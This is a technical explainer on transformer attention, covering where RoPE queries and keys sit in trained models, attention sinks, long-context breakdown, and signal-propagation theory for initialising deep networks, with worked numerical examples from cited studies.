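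### Queries and keys in trained models

Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, measured where the queries and keys of trained models lie. They ran Wikipedia text through Llama3-8B-Instruct and checked the results on Gemma-7B and OLMo-7B. They conclude that a common picture of attention is wrong, at least for models with RoPE. In that picture, queries and keys form overlapping clouds around the origin, most pairs are nearly orthogonal, and a query aligns with the few keys relevant to it.

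Before rotation, a head's keys form one tight cluster and its queries another, both away from the origin. The average cosine was generally close to 1 between two keys and between two queries, but slightly negative between a query and a key, so the two clusters are slightly more than 90° apart. In Llama 3, a single direction accounted for over 75% of the squared length of a head's queries or keys on average, ranging from about half in some heads to nearly all in others. The share would be about 1% if the vectors were spread evenly over the head's 128 dimensions.

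The zero-mean assumption therefore fails badly, including in Gemma 7B, the main model Barbero and colleagues studied. Their theorem is correct, but it assumes Gaussian queries and keys, which poorly describe the model's actual queries and keys.

The positions of the clusters also affect what a head does when it has nothing useful to retrieve. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so the head still has to attend to something. Many heads attend to the first token, which is then called an "attention sink". Wertheimer and colleagues found that this token's key is unusually short, so its score with every query is close to zero. Because ordinary scores are negative on average, a score near zero is usually the highest. With zero-mean random queries and keys, about half of the other keys would score above zero, so the same short key couldn't act as a sink.

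RoPE spreads each cluster out because it rotates every token by a different angle. As the text grew longer, the average query–key cosine first became more negative. It started to rise only beyond the training length, which was about 8,000 tokens for Llama 3 and Gemma and 2,000 for OLMo.

For example, suppose the average query and key arrows of one slow pair start 100° apart and rotate a further 80° apart over 8,192 tokens. Their cosine falls from −0.17 to −1. At a distance of 65,536 tokens, they have turned by 640°, which leaves them 20° apart with a cosine of 0.94. This chance alignment makes ordinary keys score higher than the sink. Wertheimer and colleagues argue that this failure of the sink explains why models with RoPE break down on texts longer than those in training.

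### Whether scores fall in a trained model

Li and Zhang directly tested whether attention scores decay with distance in Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on Llama. They took 100 Wikipedia texts and randomly chose ten query–key pairs from each layer, before rotation. They kept the vectors fixed, increased the distance between their positions from zero, and averaged the scores. The average fell as distance increased.

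This test uses the model's own queries and keys, so it needs no assumption about their distribution. Keeping these vectors fixed also separates the effect of RoPE from the tendency of distant words to be about different things. But a single average over random pairs can hide heads with different patterns, such as those that peak at a particular distance. The result therefore supports decay as a tendency of this model, which is compatible with the proof that RoPE alone doesn't guarantee decay.

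Some indirect evidence also comes from systems that read images. These often process a thumbnail together with a high-resolution copy, which can put matching parts of the two images thousands of positions apart. Li and Zhang gave matching parts the same position number. The average benchmark score rose from 64.57 to 65.39 with Vicuna, and from 71.72 to 72.03 with a Qwen model that has a much larger base and so rotates more slowly. The gain was larger with faster rotation, which fits their explanation, but the two systems also used different image encoders.

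### Randomness in the distance instead of the vectors

*RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, September 2026) holds the queries and keys from a trained model fixed and treats the distance between their positions as random, with every value up to the context length equally likely. The analysis therefore doesn't need to assume a distribution for the queries and keys.

Write a_i for ‖q_i‖‖k_i‖, so that pair i contributes a_i cos(Δθ_i + φ_i). If the pair completes many turns within the context, the cosine averages zero and its square averages one half. The product of two cosines with clearly different speeds also averages zero. The fast pairs together therefore have

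mean ≈ 0 and variance ≈ ½ Σ a_i², with the sum over the fast pairs.

Wu and colleagues prove limits on the error of both approximations at a finite context length. These limits hold for any fixed query and key, even when their arrows have very different lengths. Wu and colleagues list the work of Barbero and colleagues among earlier analyses that needed a particular distribution or regular arrow lengths.

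Wu and colleagues use the result to study how position can reverse a preference between two keys, such as "France" and "chair" for the query "country". If the slow pairs give "France" a constant lead of 1 and the fast pairs add a Gaussian fluctuation with variance ½, "chair" wins at about 8% of distances. Halving the fluctuation's amplitude reduces this to 0.2%, but it also makes adjacent positions harder to tell apart. Wu and colleagues show that, under further conditions, for a given lead there is a context length beyond which at least one of these problems occurs.

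The Gaussian step is an approximation, and the paper's limits on the mean and variance don't cover it. If one fast pair produced the whole fluctuation, the fluctuation would still have a variance of ½, but it would stay between −1 and 1 and could never reverse the lead. The method's estimate of reversals can therefore be wrong when the arrows are unequal, which the method allows. In the paper's plotted example, the predicted and actual distributions of scores match closely.

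They also rescaled the fast pairs in trained models without further training. Accuracy improved by up to 20 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and 25 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These are the best results among many tasks, so they show that the balance between fast and slow pairs can greatly affect accuracy, but not that the predicted limit on context length is correct.

### Which claims depend on the vectors

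| Claim | Assumption about queries and keys | Evidence from trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Scores fall with distance (Su and colleagues' illustration) | Aligned in every pair | The average falls in Vicuna-7B, but some heads in Gemma 7B peak at a chosen distance |
| The expected score is zero at every distance (Barbero and colleagues) | Independent, with zero means | The means are far from zero in Llama 3, Gemma and OLMo |
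| The expected score is μ_qᵀR_Δμ_k (Li and Zhang) | Independent, with any means | The means have to be measured, and matching queries and keys are not independent |
| A similar key's lead shrinks with distance (Men and colleagues) | Independent coordinates with equal variance; the key is the query plus noise | The predicted limit was close for Llama2-7B but about eight times too low for a small model |
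| For any query, some key scores highest at any chosen distance (Barbero and colleagues) | None | Gemma 7B has heads of this kind |
| Fast pairs average zero over distance, with variance ½Σa_i² (Wu and colleagues) | None | Holds for any vectors if the context is long enough |

### Signal propagation in an untrained network

If every layer of an untrained network doubled the variance of its input, the variance would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰ over 100 layers, and training would fail. Engineers use signal propagation theory to calculate how each component changes the mean, the variance and the correlation between tokens, so that they can choose initial weights that prevent this.

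For a layer that multiplies n inputs by independent weights with mean 0 and variance σ_w², the output variance is

n σ_w² (σ² + μ²),

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the inputs. If μ is zero, weights with variance 1/n keep the variance constant.

Attention also requires the correlation between tokens. In an untrained network, the attention scores are usually similar, so each token receives roughly the average of all the value vectors. If L tokens each have variance σ² and any two have correlation r, their average has variance

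σ² (r + (1 − r)/L).

Attention would preserve 0.4% of the variance if the 256 tokens were independent, but it preserves 22% when their correlation is 0.22. An analysis that treats the tokens of a text as independent can therefore underestimate the preserved variance by a factor of more than 50 at the first layer.

### Counting repeated words

Kedia, Zaidi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Get Stable*, derive the initial correlation from how often words recur. Two occurrences of the same word have the same embedding, so their correlation is 1. Different words have independent random embeddings, with correlation 0. The average correlation is therefore the chance that two different positions, chosen at random, hold the same word. If word i occurs N_i times in a text of L tokens, this is

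r = Σ N_i(N_i − 1) / (L(L − 1)).

In a four-token text where one word occurs twice and the others once, r is 2 × 1/(4 × 3) = 1/6.

For longer texts, they use Zipf's law, by which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so that the second most common word occurs half as often as the most common one. Two random tokens match with a probability equal to the sum of the squared frequencies, which is approximately

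π²/(6 (ln V)²)

for a vocabulary of V words. With V = 32,000, this gives 0.015.

The network in their test was a version of BERT, an older model that predicts missing words. Its input at each position is the sum of three vectors, one for the word, one for the position and one for which of two text segments the word belongs to. All three have the same variance, so the total correlation is the average of the three separate ones. The position vectors are all different and contribute 0. Two random tokens fall in the same segment with probability 2/3 if the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere. The prediction is therefore

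(0.015 + 0.667 + 0)/3 = 0.227.

The measured correlation, for texts of 256 tokens, was 0.221.

This agreement confirms that the predicted correlation of the combined embeddings at initialisation is about right, but it can't distinguish Zipf's law from other word-frequency distributions, or even from no repetition. The segment vectors alone contribute 0.222, and word repetition adds only 0.005. Without any repeated words, the prediction would have been slightly closer to the measured value.

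Repetition matters more in a model with RoPE, which has no segment vectors and adds no position vectors to its input. Its initial correlation would be about 0.015, and over 256 tokens attention would preserve nearly five times as much variance as it would with independent tokens. The true correlation is probably higher, because a passage about whales uses the word "whale" far more often than text in general does.

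The rest of the theory doesn't depend on Zipf's law. For speech, Kedia and colleagues measured the correlation of the inputs as 0.29 and used that value in the same formulas.

### How well the formulas work before training

Kedia and colleagues then followed the signal through entire untrained networks with real text as input. Their predictions for the sizes of activations and gradients were off by 6.8% on average, and they report errors within 10% for networks with up to 768 layers. This agreement is much stronger evidence than the match in the embeddings, because errors in the individual formulas could have accumulated over hundreds of layers.

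The theory also helped with training. In a 192-layer BERT-type model, initial weights and scaling factors based on the formulas reduced perplexity from 17.2 to 12.9. A 768-layer model that had failed to train with the standard method trained successfully with these settings. The results show that accurate predictions about random weights are useful, since every network starts from them, but not that the formulas describe the network after training.

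### What is known about trained networks

Kedia and colleagues checked two trained models. In a 48-layer model, the variance of the activations still grew roughly in proportion to depth after 100,000 training steps. In a 64-layer model with 30 billion parameters, the gradients still followed the predicted curve after 150,000 steps.

Variance can grow in proportion to depth without random weights. In these models, each layer takes a normalised copy of the activation as input and adds its output to the original. Normalisation keeps the outputs similar in size, and if each output is roughly perpendicular to the activation it is added to, their squared lengths add. Learned outputs that use new directions would therefore produce the same linear growth as random ones. The result rules out outputs that all point the same way, which would multiply the variance by about 2,300 over 48 layers, rather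 than by 48.

An average over tokens can also hide exceptions. For example, the massive activation in Qwen3-4B appears at a single layer, so it doesn't follow a straight line.

Kedia and colleagues use the growth in variance to explain why Gromov and colleagues could remove many of the deeper layers of Llama-2-70B with little effect on question answering. Each late layer adds little relative to the already large activation. But in an 80-layer model, the last 40 layers would together add as much variance as the first 40. If the combined output of those last 40 layers were perpendicular to the existing activation, it would turn the activation by 45°, so variance growth is at most part of the explanation.

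Neither check on a trained model measured the correlation between tokens, the quantity that depends on text. Training changes this correlation from the first layer, because different words no longer have independent embeddings. Shravan measured an average cosine of 0.13 between the embeddings of Llama-3.2-1B, almost ten times the contribution from repeated words.

The correlation between tokens rises with depth even without training. Uniform attention gives every token the same average. ReLU outputs are never negative, so ReLU layers give two unrelated tokens a correlation of 1/π, or about 0.32. Kedia and colleagues cite earlier work in which all the tokens of an untrained network became almost identical after 12 layers. The average cosines above 0.85 that Holmström and colleagues found in trained models are therefore not, alone, evidence of learning. The sharp fall in the last two layers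 is better evidence, because a stack of random layers with the same statistics would move the correlation towards a stable value and keep it there.

The formula for attention also doesn't apply to individual heads that have learned to attend selectively. If 256 tokens had independent value vectors, a head that attended to them uniformly would preserve 0.4% of their variance, while a head that copied only the previous token would preserve all of it. A head that attended almost entirely to the first token would give nearly every position the same output, however different the other tokens were.
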